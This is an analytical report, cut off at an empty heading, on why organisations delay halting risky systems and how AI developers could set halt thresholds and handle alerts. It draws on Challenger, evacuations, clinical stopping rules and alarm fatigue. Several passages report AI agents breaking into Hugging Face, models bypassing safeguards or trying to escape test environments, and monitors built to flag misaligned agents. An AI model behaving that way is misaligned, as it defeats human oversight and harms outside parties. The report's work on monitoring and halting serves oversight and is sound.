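In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan put more weight on the years before the launch than on schedule pressure, the more obvious explanation. She described how engineers first found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design allowed for no such damage. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin and a second ring behind it, and approved further flights. When the damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.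 Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and both engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe. Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The chance of 24 flights without a disaster was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

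Better use of the existing records would have helped more. On the eve of the launch, the discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had been warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights, and found O-ring damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Nobody had put those figures together before the launch, much as nobody at OpenAI combined the signs of May, June and July 2026.

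Vaughan's account of how experts can stop taking a warning seriously is persuasive, but it is one case, reconstructed after a disaster. A fair test would also count the accepted anomalies that never led to an accident. The idea probably applies best to AI teams that repeatedly see a model do something slightly wrong without consequences, since they have time to get used to it, unlike an evacuee who meets the danger once.

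### Pilots who keep to the plan

Pilots sometimes continue with a plan after conditions have changed, which aviation researchers call plan continuation error. Airlines try to prevent this with a written rule that crews should abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned at a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, found that crews abandon the landing in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. Nearly all the others end safely, which gives crews more reason to think the rule is stricter than necessary.

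Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Pilots flew through the storm in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters. They were more likely to do so when following another aircraft, when more than 15 minutes late, and after dark. The influence of the aircraft in front resembles that of the other people in the smoke-filled room experiment, although a pilot who sees another aircraft get through has learned something about the weather. Lateness looks more like an incentive to continue.

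Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) used a flight simulator to test whether pilots continue into bad weather mainly because of the effort they have already put into the flight. Bad weather appeared either early or late in the journey. Pilots who met it early flew further into it and judged it to be better than the other group did. If past effort had been the main cause, those who met it late would have flown further. Experienced pilots turned back sooner. At least in this experiment, pilots continued because they misread the conditions, so a clearer view of the weather might have helped them.

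### Investing more after a failure

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a decision after it has turned out badly. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested it in 1976 with 240 business students, each playing a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The others learned that a previous executive had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

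| | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student made the first choice | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Somebody else made it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students gave a struggling division $3.64 million more if they had chosen it themselves, a difference that the division's need for money does not explain. Staw concluded that people responsible for a failure invest more to justify their first decision. For an AI developer, this would mean that the manager who approved a release is the wrong person to judge complaints about it.

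Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) looked for the effect in marketing decisions and found little evidence of it in seven comparisons with 365 participants. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009) suggested that people who choose a project escalate more because they usually liked it better to begin with. Once the researchers accounted for these preferences, responsibility made no further difference. However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues did find that people responsible for the original decision escalate more.

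Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may see a bad loan more clearly, or they may want to blame it on their predecessors. A new reviewer could therefore speed up a halt, but this research does not show by how much.

### Would a clearer warning persuade a company to stop?

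All these explanations assume that people would stop if they understood the danger. A company might understand it well and still prefer to continue. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $2 million, and a suspected fault, if real, would cause $10 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $1.5 million in compensation and lost business. At a 30% chance that the fault is real, the expected harm is $3 million, so a halt is worthwhile for society, but the developer's own expected loss is only $450,000. Even if a better warning confirmed the fault, the developer would lose $1.5 million by continuing and $2 million by stopping. Stopping would become the more profitable choice only if the halt cost less or the developer had to pay for more of the harm.

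Companies do face such pressure. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal reasons to avoid restricting a model, besides the loss of customers to less careful rivals. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers were getting days for work that had once taken months. Both reports relied largely on unnamed staff, and they concern pressure to release a model, which may be stronger than the pressure to keep one running.

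Anthropic has also delayed a release at some commercial risk. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure about the model's safety. The delay may have let OpenAI reach consumers first, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude became available to the public in March 2023.

Anthropic's share price rose in November 2026 after the company postponed training its next model, which seems to be evidence to the contrary, but the rumours about encryption may explain part of the rise. The delay may also have helped the company's reputation, since Nolan reported that more than 100 people had recently protested outside its headquarters and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

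More importantly, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it delayed the next one, whereas a rollback or shutdown interrupts a product that customers already use. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the share price about how investors would respond to an emergency halt.

Competition would matter less if rivals stopped together. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter on slowing AI development within hours of its publication. Axios noted that Anthropic repeated its call for a wider slowdown when it disclosed its own training pause. But endorsing a letter is easy, and if a company wants to slow down only when its rivals do, competition is still affecting its decisions.

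If uncertainty causes the delay, companies should take a long time to resolve doubtful warnings even when a halt would cost little, whereas if incentives cause it, they should be slow to make expensive halts even when the danger is clear. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a hacking test continue fits the uncertainty explanation better, since stopping one internal test would have cost little revenue. The GPT-4o update of 2025 fits both, because the ratings that reassured the company also suggested that customers would like the product. Companies have published too few cases, and too little about what each halt would have cost, to separate the two causes reliably.

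| Cause of delay | Evidence among evacuees | Evidence in organisations | How well it transfers to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking confirmation | Strong, across many hazards | All 13 interviews with emergency managers mentioned checking the threat | Well, though developers have published little about their discussions |
| Reassurance from other people's calm | Good in laboratory experiments with smoke | Pilots were more likely to enter storms behind another aircraft | Plausibly, when a team can see the same ambiguous sign |
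| Keeping to a routine or plan | Common, but hard to separate from doubt about the danger | Crews abandon about 3% of unstable approaches | Fairly well, especially for tests and scheduled releases |
| Repeated anomalies that come to seem normal | Little, since most people meet the danger once | Detailed but from few cases, chiefly Challenger | Plausibly, for teams that see similar alerts every day |
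| Defending an earlier decision | Little direct evidence | Staw's experiment, with mixed replications | Uncertain |
| Unclear thresholds, slow approval or no prepared message | Matters mainly through late official warnings | Reported at Oroville and by emergency managers | Well, because developers also need authority and a working procedure |
| Fear of blame or embarrassment | Disputed | A quarter of hurricane agencies consider needless evacuations; managers fear for their careers | Fairly well, but nobody has measured it |
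| Cost and competition | Travel costs discourage over half of coastal householders | Lateness among pilots; few hurricane agencies consider business costs | The motive is stronger than for officials, but its effect on halt delay is unmeasured |

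## How much evidence should be enough to halt?

A developer should halt an AI system when the probability of real danger exceeds the cost of halting divided by the loss that halting would avert. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. It often justifies a halt even when the danger is probably not real. Checking the warning before halting can still be better, but only if little harm builds up during the check or if stopping and restarting is expensive.

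### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters use the rule to advise people such as road crews, who must decide whether to grit the roads before a possible frost. Gritting costs *C* whether or not the frost comes. Without it, the crew's employer loses *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which the user should take whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

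Anyone who follows this rule will have many false alarms. If forecasts of 10% are accurate, nine out of ten precautions taken at that level will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though each was sensible when it was taken.

In the earlier example of a company's incentives, a halt cost $2 million and a real fault would have caused $10 million of harm, so the threshold was 20%. But the developer would have paid only $1.5 million of that harm. If it counted only its own losses, its threshold would be 2 divided by 1.5, which is more than 1, so no probability of a fault could justify a halt. Someone therefore has to decide whose losses count before anyone can use the rule.

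Only the loss that a halt would prevent counts toward *L*. If half the $10 million of harm has already happened, halting prevents $5 million and the threshold rises to 40%. For an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, switching off the developer's own copy may prevent very little harm.

Smaller halts are justified at lower probabilities. Suppose the developer could switch off one feature for $100,000 and avert $8 million of the $10 million. That is worthwhile at any probability above 1.25%. A full halt would cost another $1.9 million and avert the remaining $2 million, so the extra step is worthwhile only above 95%. Between those two probabilities, the developer should switch off the feature and leave everything else running.

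### Check first or halt first?

Staff who receive an ambiguous warning can usually get more evidence by waiting. Waiting makes sense only if that evidence could change their decision and is worth more than the harm that occurs in the meantime.

Suppose a three-day halt costs $6 million, spread evenly, or about $83,000 an hour. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real. A real danger does *r* million dollars of harm for every hour the system runs. A four-hour check clears 90% of false alarms and never clears a real danger. There is then a 28% chance that the warning still stands after the check, made up of a 20% chance that the danger is real and an 8% chance that it is a false alarm the check failed to clear.

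- **Check first, with the system running.** The four hours cause 0.2 × 4*r* = 0.8*r* of harm on average. The developer then needs the three-day halt 28% of the time, which adds 0.28 × 6 = 1.68. The total is 0.8*r* + 1.68.
- **Halt for three days without checking.** This costs 6.
- **Halt first, and check while stopped.** The first four hours cost 0.33 for certain. The other 68 cost 5.67, but the developer pays for them only 28% of the time, which adds 1.59. The total is 1.92.

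The developer could also leave the system running and repair it over the same three days, which would cause 0.2 × 72*r* = 14.4*r* of harm on average. The table gives the average cost of each option in millions of dollars.

| Harm per hour if the danger is real | Keep running | Check first | Halt without checking | Halt first, then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 1.44 | 1.76 | 6 | 1.92 |
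| $0.2 million | 2.88 | 1.84 | 6 | 1.92 |
| $1 million | 14.40 | 2.48 | 6 | 1.92 |
| $6 million | 86.40 | 6.48 | 6 | 1.92 |

In this example, checking the warning before halting is the best choice only when the harm is between about $0.12 million and $0.3 million an hour. Below that range, the developer does best to keep the system running and repair it. Above it, halting first and then checking costs less. A manager who compared checking first only with an unchecked halt would keep a very dangerous system running while staff investigated, because checking first is the cheaper of those two until the harm reaches $5.4 million an hour.

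Halting first does well because stopping for four hours costs much less than stopping for three days. The $0.3 million figure does not depend on how long the check takes, because harm and stoppage costs both build up by the hour. Each hour of checking with the system running causes an average of 0.2*r* million dollars of harm. Each hour of checking with it stopped costs $83,000, but 28% of the time the developer would have had to pay for that hour anyway, so stopping adds $60,000 an hour on average. The two are equal when *r* is 0.3.

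Clinical trials already use this option. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) explains that when a treatment may be causing harm, researchers can temporarily stop enrolling patients while they investigate.

Restart costs favour checking first. Suppose every halt, however short, also costs $1 million in failed customer systems and engineers' time. The developer pays this every time if it halts first, but only 28% of the time if it checks first. The break-even point then rises from $0.3 million to $1.2 million an hour. Training runs that can resume from a saved copy should have low restart costs, whereas a service that hospitals or other companies depend on could have very high ones.

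The risk of irreversible harm favours halting before checking. Suppose a real danger has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss during the four-hour check, perhaps because someone steals the model's weights. That adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = $2 million to the average cost of checking first, which makes halting first the better choice even if the hourly harm is zero. Such a loss can happen quickly. At OpenAI on 19 July 2026, secrets were exposed less than three hours after the alert. Halting can also do permanent damage, for instance if a medical service fails, and the cost of halting should include that damage.

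The least realistic assumption is that the check never misses a real danger. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the run continue, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the check misses one real danger in ten, and the harm then continues for the rest of the three days, halting first costs 1.81 + 1.36*r*. When *r* is above about $3.1 million an hour, the full three-day halt becomes the cheapest option, because even a small chance of restarting a dangerous system adds more to the expected cost than staying halted does.

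### Adding up weak signals

A run of complaints can greatly change the probability of danger, even if each one hardly changes it alone. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is a standard way to add them up. Factories first used it to detect small changes in production, and health agencies now use it to detect outbreaks.

Suppose complaints about an assistant normally arrive at 2 an hour, and the developer fears that a faulty update would raise this to 4. In the version of the chart described in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, each hour receives a score. The score is the logarithm of how many times likelier that hour's count is at the feared rate than at the normal one. If complaints arrive independently of one another, an hour with *x* complaints scores *x* ln 2 − 2, or about 0.69*x* − 2. The running total is

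Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ ln 2 − 2), starting from C₀ = 0.

An hour with three or more complaints raises the total, and an hour with two or fewer lowers it. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a quiet week could push it so low that a later rise in complaints would go unnoticed.

| Hour | Complaints | Score | Running total | Chance of at least this many in a normal hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
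| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.47 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.16 | 4.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.47 | 5.9 | 5% |

If the developer has set the limit at 4, the alarm goes off in the third hour. None of these hours is unusual on its own. Even an hour with six or more complaints would occur by chance about once every two and a half days.

Staff can turn the total into a probability for the cost-loss rule. A total of 4.4 means that the three counts are about 81 times as likely at 4 complaints an hour as at 2. If staff gave the update a 1% chance of being faulty before the release, and any fault would have appeared from the first hour, the counts would raise the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of 45%. After two hours, the probability would have been only 9%. A developer with a 20% threshold should therefore halt in the third hour. One with a 1.25% threshold for switching off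 a single feature should have done so after the first hour, when the probability was already about 2%.

With scores of this kind, the average time between the chart's false alarms is at least e to the power of the limit, in hours. That minimum is about 55 hours for a limit of 4 and about 403 hours, or 17 days, for a limit of 6. But with a limit of 6, the alarm would not have come even in the fourth hour, when the total was only 5.9.

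*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent version that needs no logarithms after setup. Staff would subtract about 2.9 from each hour's complaints and set the limit at about 5.8. Heidema and colleagues found that such charts are unreliable when the normal rate is estimated from too little data. Across the cases they examined, a chart with an estimated rate had a 40% to 60% chance of raising false alarms more often than its designers intended. Earlier advice was to collect at least 200 observations first, but for very rare events even 1,000 left considerable uncertainty.

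They corrected the limits for this uncertainty and tested the method on past reports of chikungunya, a viral disease, among travellers. It detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. But three days after a release, a developer has only 72 hourly counts for the new version, and counts from the old version may be a poor guide to what is normal for the new one.

A rise on the chart could also come from a sale that doubles the number of customers rather than from a fault. Comparing complaints with the number of conversations would help to distinguish these causes. Complaints that all come from one angry customer, or that follow a news story, aren't independent, so they make the total look more convincing than it is.

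### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

Each additional look at the data increases the chance that a harmless fluctuation will seem alarming. Clinical researchers have the same problem when they compare two treatments several times during a trial. They often call a difference significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time between equally good treatments. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeating that test would produce a false positive, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

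| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level needed at each look to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten unrelated tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. For ten looks at the same growing dataset, the figure is only 19%, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. With enough looks, though, a false positive becomes almost certain.

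Pocock applied the correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as if researchers had planned to analyse the results five times. At the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference passed the ordinary 5% test but not the corrected one, and Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". Of the 38 investigators who answered Pocock's question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

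Later designs distribute the strictness differently across looks at the data. Ciolino and colleagues describe the O'Brien-Fleming design, which requires very strong evidence at early looks and relaxes to nearly the ordinary standard at the end. Another method, alpha spending, lets researchers change the timing of their looks while still controlling the overall risk of a false alarm. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* shows that developers can use the same methods for the A/B tests they run before a release.

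Requiring stronger evidence to stop a trial early makes much more sense when the evidence suggests that a drug works than when it suggests harm, because the earlier a harmful trial stops, the more harm is prevented. In *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) argue that it is probably prudent to stop a trial for harm on less evidence than for benefit, though they consider how much less an open question.

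Some trials specify how much less evidence is needed to stop for harm than for benefit. In the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, researchers planned their first look at the data after about a quarter of the patients had enrolled. Results would cross the limit for harm by chance alone in about one in 110 trials, and the limit for benefit in about one in 130,000.

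Stopping rules written in words can be less consistent than those written in numbers. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* also requires less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, yet one of its grounds for stopping is proof "beyond reasonable doubt" that the harm is unacceptable. A monitoring committee could read that phrase as a very high standard.

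An AI service has no planned final analysis, so Pocock's correction does not apply directly. The developer has to choose how often it can tolerate a false alarm, as it would when setting a CUSUM limit, and account for how many things it monitors. If it runs 50 independent charts that each raise a false alarm every 500 hours on average, staff will receive one about every ten hours.

Significance tests also don't give the probability of harm, which the cost-loss rule requires. A result significant at the 1% level would rarely occur by chance alone, but that doesn't mean the probability of harm is 99%. Tyson and colleagues recommend adding Bayesian analyses, which calculate the probability of harm by combining the data with a starting estimate, such as the 1% chance of a faulty update in the earlier example. People need to be able to defend that starting estimate.

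### Counting back from the time a halt takes

People can wait for better evidence only while they still have time to act. Evacuation planners therefore estimate how long it will take everyone to leave and count back from the moment the danger could arrive.

Wildfire commanders often tell residents to leave when the fire crosses a landmark such as a ridge. In 2005, Cova and colleagues proposed that planners calculate where to put this line. Their method models how fast fire spreads, given the local vegetation, wind and slope, and works outwards from the town to find every point from which a fire could arrive within a set time, such as three hours. The boundary of that area is the trigger, and it lies further out on the upwind side because fire travels faster with the wind. When researchers applied the method to Julian, a small mountain town in southern California, they assumed that an evacuation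 would take two hours, so a three-hour boundary left one hour to spare.

That margin matters because conditions change. Suppose a fire two miles from a town is moving towards it at one mile an hour, and residents need an hour and a half to leave. Officials order them out at 1 p.m., with half an hour to spare. At 1:30 the wind triples the fire's speed. The fire will now arrive at 2 p.m., half an hour before everyone can get out.

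People may need a full 24 hours after an evacuation order to get ready and leave, so officials have to order hurricane evacuations while the forecast is still uncertain. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) used the paths of past Atlantic storms to estimate how often these evacuations are false alarms. If officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

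Regnier (2020) later studied official forecasts from 2014 to 2018 in *What Is Six Hours Worth?* and found that small gains in speed also help. In some regions where officials decide two to three days ahead, every six hours they save can cut the false-alarm rate by more than 10%.

An AI developer can count back in the same way if it knows how fast a problem is growing. Suppose the share of an assistant's answers that are faulty doubles every six hours, and the developer wants to stop it before it reaches 16%. If a rollback takes 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, engineers have to start when the share is 1%. If they could finish in 12 hours, they could wait until it reached 4%, when the evidence would be much clearer. A faster rollback therefore gives staff more time to distinguish a real fault from a false alarm.

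The count has to include the whole delay before the halt takes effect. If staff need another 12 hours to interpret the warning and agree to act, they must start that process when the share is 0.25%, which may be too small to notice. Preparing a stopgap, or deciding in advance who can order the halt, may be easier than building a detector that sensitive.

### What the formulas cannot supply

Regnier could estimate probabilities from a long record of storms. Developers have no comparable record for a model that starts doing something new, so their estimates can differ enough to lead them to opposite decisions, even if they all apply the rule correctly. NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, and its engineers at about 1 in 100. If a delay had been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, the rule would have favored launching under the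 managers' estimate and delaying under the engineers'.

The losses are equally open to dispute. People disagree about how to compare deaths with lost revenue, and about how much harm one company's halt would prevent if a competitor carried on. The rule is almost useless when the possible loss is very large. If a $6 million halt might prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is a probability of 6 in a million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from an unfamiliar model is just above or just below that, and a developer that applied the threshold literally might never switch the system back on.

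For less severe dangers, people may not have to agree on how likely the danger is. They can instead calculate the probability at which their decision would change. In the example of the four-hour check, if a real danger would do $1 million of harm an hour, halting the system during the check is cheaper than leaving it running whenever the danger is more than about 7% likely. An engineer who thinks the danger is 40% likely and a manager who thinks it is 10% likely should both want to halt the system while they check.

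Nobody knows how to count some warnings, still, such as the expert testers' unease about GPT-4o. OpenAI could record each such objection and whether it turned out to be right. After 20 objections, it would have a rough starting probability that a new one is right. But it had made only five major updates of that kind within a year, so even if testers objected to every update, collecting 20 objections would take four years at that rate.

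## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

False alarms probably make people less likely to act on the next warning, and slower when they do. The effect seems small after one or two needless evacuations and larger among people who receive alerts all day. AI developers will face this problem even with an accurate monitor, because the dangers they look for are so rare that most alerts will be false.

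### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks, or runs, a day, and 10 of those runs are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are real. The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, but there are so many of them that the remaining 0.1% produce 100 false alerts. Catching all ten dangerous runs instead of nine would raise the share of real alerts only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

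Under the cost-loss rule, an 8% chance of danger can easily justify stopping one run for a few minutes. But someone who dismisses every alert will be right 92% of the time, so they may feel comfortable dismissing alerts until they miss a real danger.

Staff who haven't become complacent can also miss real alerts if there are too many to read. If engineers adjusted the monitor to catch 99% of dangerous runs, and it then wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,010 alerts a day. A team with time to read 109 of them, chosen at random, would find about one dangerous run, compared with nine at the earlier, less sensitive setting.

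### How many alerts AI developers receive

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for the system that monitors coding agents inside the company. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), the system had examined tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate alert that a person had to review, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, from at most one run in 20,000. Many were benign positives set off by the company's own tests.

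Seven alerts a day is manageable, but a monitor can also produce few alerts because it misses misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how often the system did so in ordinary use.

Mills (2026) reported much larger numbers in September. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing safeguards or escaping a test environment. The total included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most cases had caused no known harm outside the companies. Because these were incidents and not alerts, they do not show what share of alerts is false.

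A small percentage of runs can create a large workload. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts to examine.

Examining even one case can take days. Semafor reports that three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

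### Two hurricanes and an earthquake that never came

When earlier false alarms make people disregard a warning, researchers call it the cry wolf effect. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 people outside shops in two South Carolina towns.

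*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% of respondents left for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran. About three-quarters made the same choice both times. When asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 21% said no, but only a few of these blamed the false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both storms.

Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in people's decisions. However, Fran was the stronger storm, so even more people might have left if Bertha had not missed. Dow also believed that officials had lost credibility. Of the people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials. The team interviewed nobody before Bertha, so the survey cannot show whether the false alarms caused this distrust.

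In another false alarm, Iben Browning predicted that a major earthquake would strike around New Madrid, Missouri, on about 3 December 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but the publicity alarmed many residents, and no earthquake came. Atwood and Major (1998) studied the aftermath. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists their work among the studies that found false alarms had little effect on how people regard or respond to later warnings. But residents could blame Browning and still trust seismologists, so the episode is weak evidence about repeated false alarms from one source.

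### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes provide a better test because the same weather service issues many warnings and most are false (74% over five years, according to Trainor and colleagues). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. According to Trainor and colleagues' review, an earlier paper by Simmons and Sutter found that a high local false-alarm rate made deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely.

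Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that casualty figures cannot show whether anyone ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast might have both more false alarms and more dangerous tornadoes, for instance because more strike at night.

Trainor and colleagues therefore telephoned 804 households after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked people what they had done. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what people thought it was.

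Households in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to act on a warning. For each ten-percentage-point difference in the rate, the odds that a household took some protective action were about 18% lower. If 80% of households would act in one county, about 77% would act in another with a rate ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower for the same difference.

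It is odd that false alarms would affect people who do not seem to notice them. People may become slower to react without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some way missing from the model. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Only 11% of the numbers they called led to an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. Most of the events included a real tornado, which may have made earlier false alarms seem less important.

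Households without an emergency plan had 54% lower odds of acting than households with one, about the same difference as that associated with a 38-point rise in the false-alarm rate. The plans themselves may explain only part of this, because cautious people may be more likely both to make plans and to take shelter.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dow studied people's reactions to two evacuations, while the tornado researchers compared places where false alarms had been frequent for years with places where they were less common. People also have days to check a hurricane forecast, but checking a tornado warning may use up the few minutes they have to take shelter.

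People who lose trust in an alarm may start checking whether it is real before they act. In Carnation, Washington, the siren that warns of a dam failure has repeatedly given false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren had sounded that day, "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". False alarms can therefore cause milling. In an AI company, they would lengthen the interpreting stage of halt delay even if staff opened every alert promptly.

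### Salting the roads in a laboratory

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions under controlled conditions. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company across 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

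A computer advised the students when to salt. For some groups it recommended salting when the chance of freezing was as low as 10%, and for others only when it was at least 40%. Half of the groups also saw the chance of freezing each night. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the results for the 354 students in the final analysis. The costs are averages per night, based on the chance of freezing rather than on whether it froze.

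| Lowest chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Advice to salt that was false | Cost with advice alone | Cost with advice and the chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received only a temperature forecast averaged $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms was no better than no advice. Fewer false alarms helped up to a point, but a computer set to recommend salting only at a 40% chance of freezing missed many nights when salting was worthwhile. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice. At the 20% threshold, also telling students the chance of freezing saved $59 a night, and they followed the advice more closely.

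The false-alarm rates in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, well below the invented AI monitor's 92%. The students also risked only a small cash prize and finished in one session. Although the experiment is good evidence about how to word a warning, it is weak evidence about how someone will respond after a year of false alarms.

### Hospital alarms and on-call engineers

Hospitals call it alarm fatigue when staff hear so many false alarms that they respond slowly, turn down the volume or stop noticing them. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

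Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had faced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The nurses may have grown used to the alarms, or they may have been busier. LeClerc supports the first explanation by citing experiments outside hospitals in which people responded more slowly to alarms that were right less often.

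Other experiments that LeClerc cites found that some people respond to all alarms or none, while others act on about as many alarms as they expect to be real. Matching responses to the odds in this way works poorly when real alerts are rare. If staff investigated a random 8% of the invented monitor's 109 daily alerts, they would find an average of about three of the 36 dangerous runs flagged every four days.

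An on-call team at an AI developer is more like the staff of a hospital ward than the residents of a coastal town. Both the team and the ward staff are trained, see alerts every day, have other work to do and soon learn which kinds are usually harmless. But a nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, while an engineer may have to read a very long transcript and so has an even stronger reason to put the alert aside.

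The executives who could withdraw a whole product are more like the South Carolina householders. They rarely face that decision, each response is expensive, and they have time to ask for more information. One or two false alarms might therefore do little to change their behaviour, but the on-call staff who decide which warnings reach them may already be ignoring alarms.

### What needless halts cost

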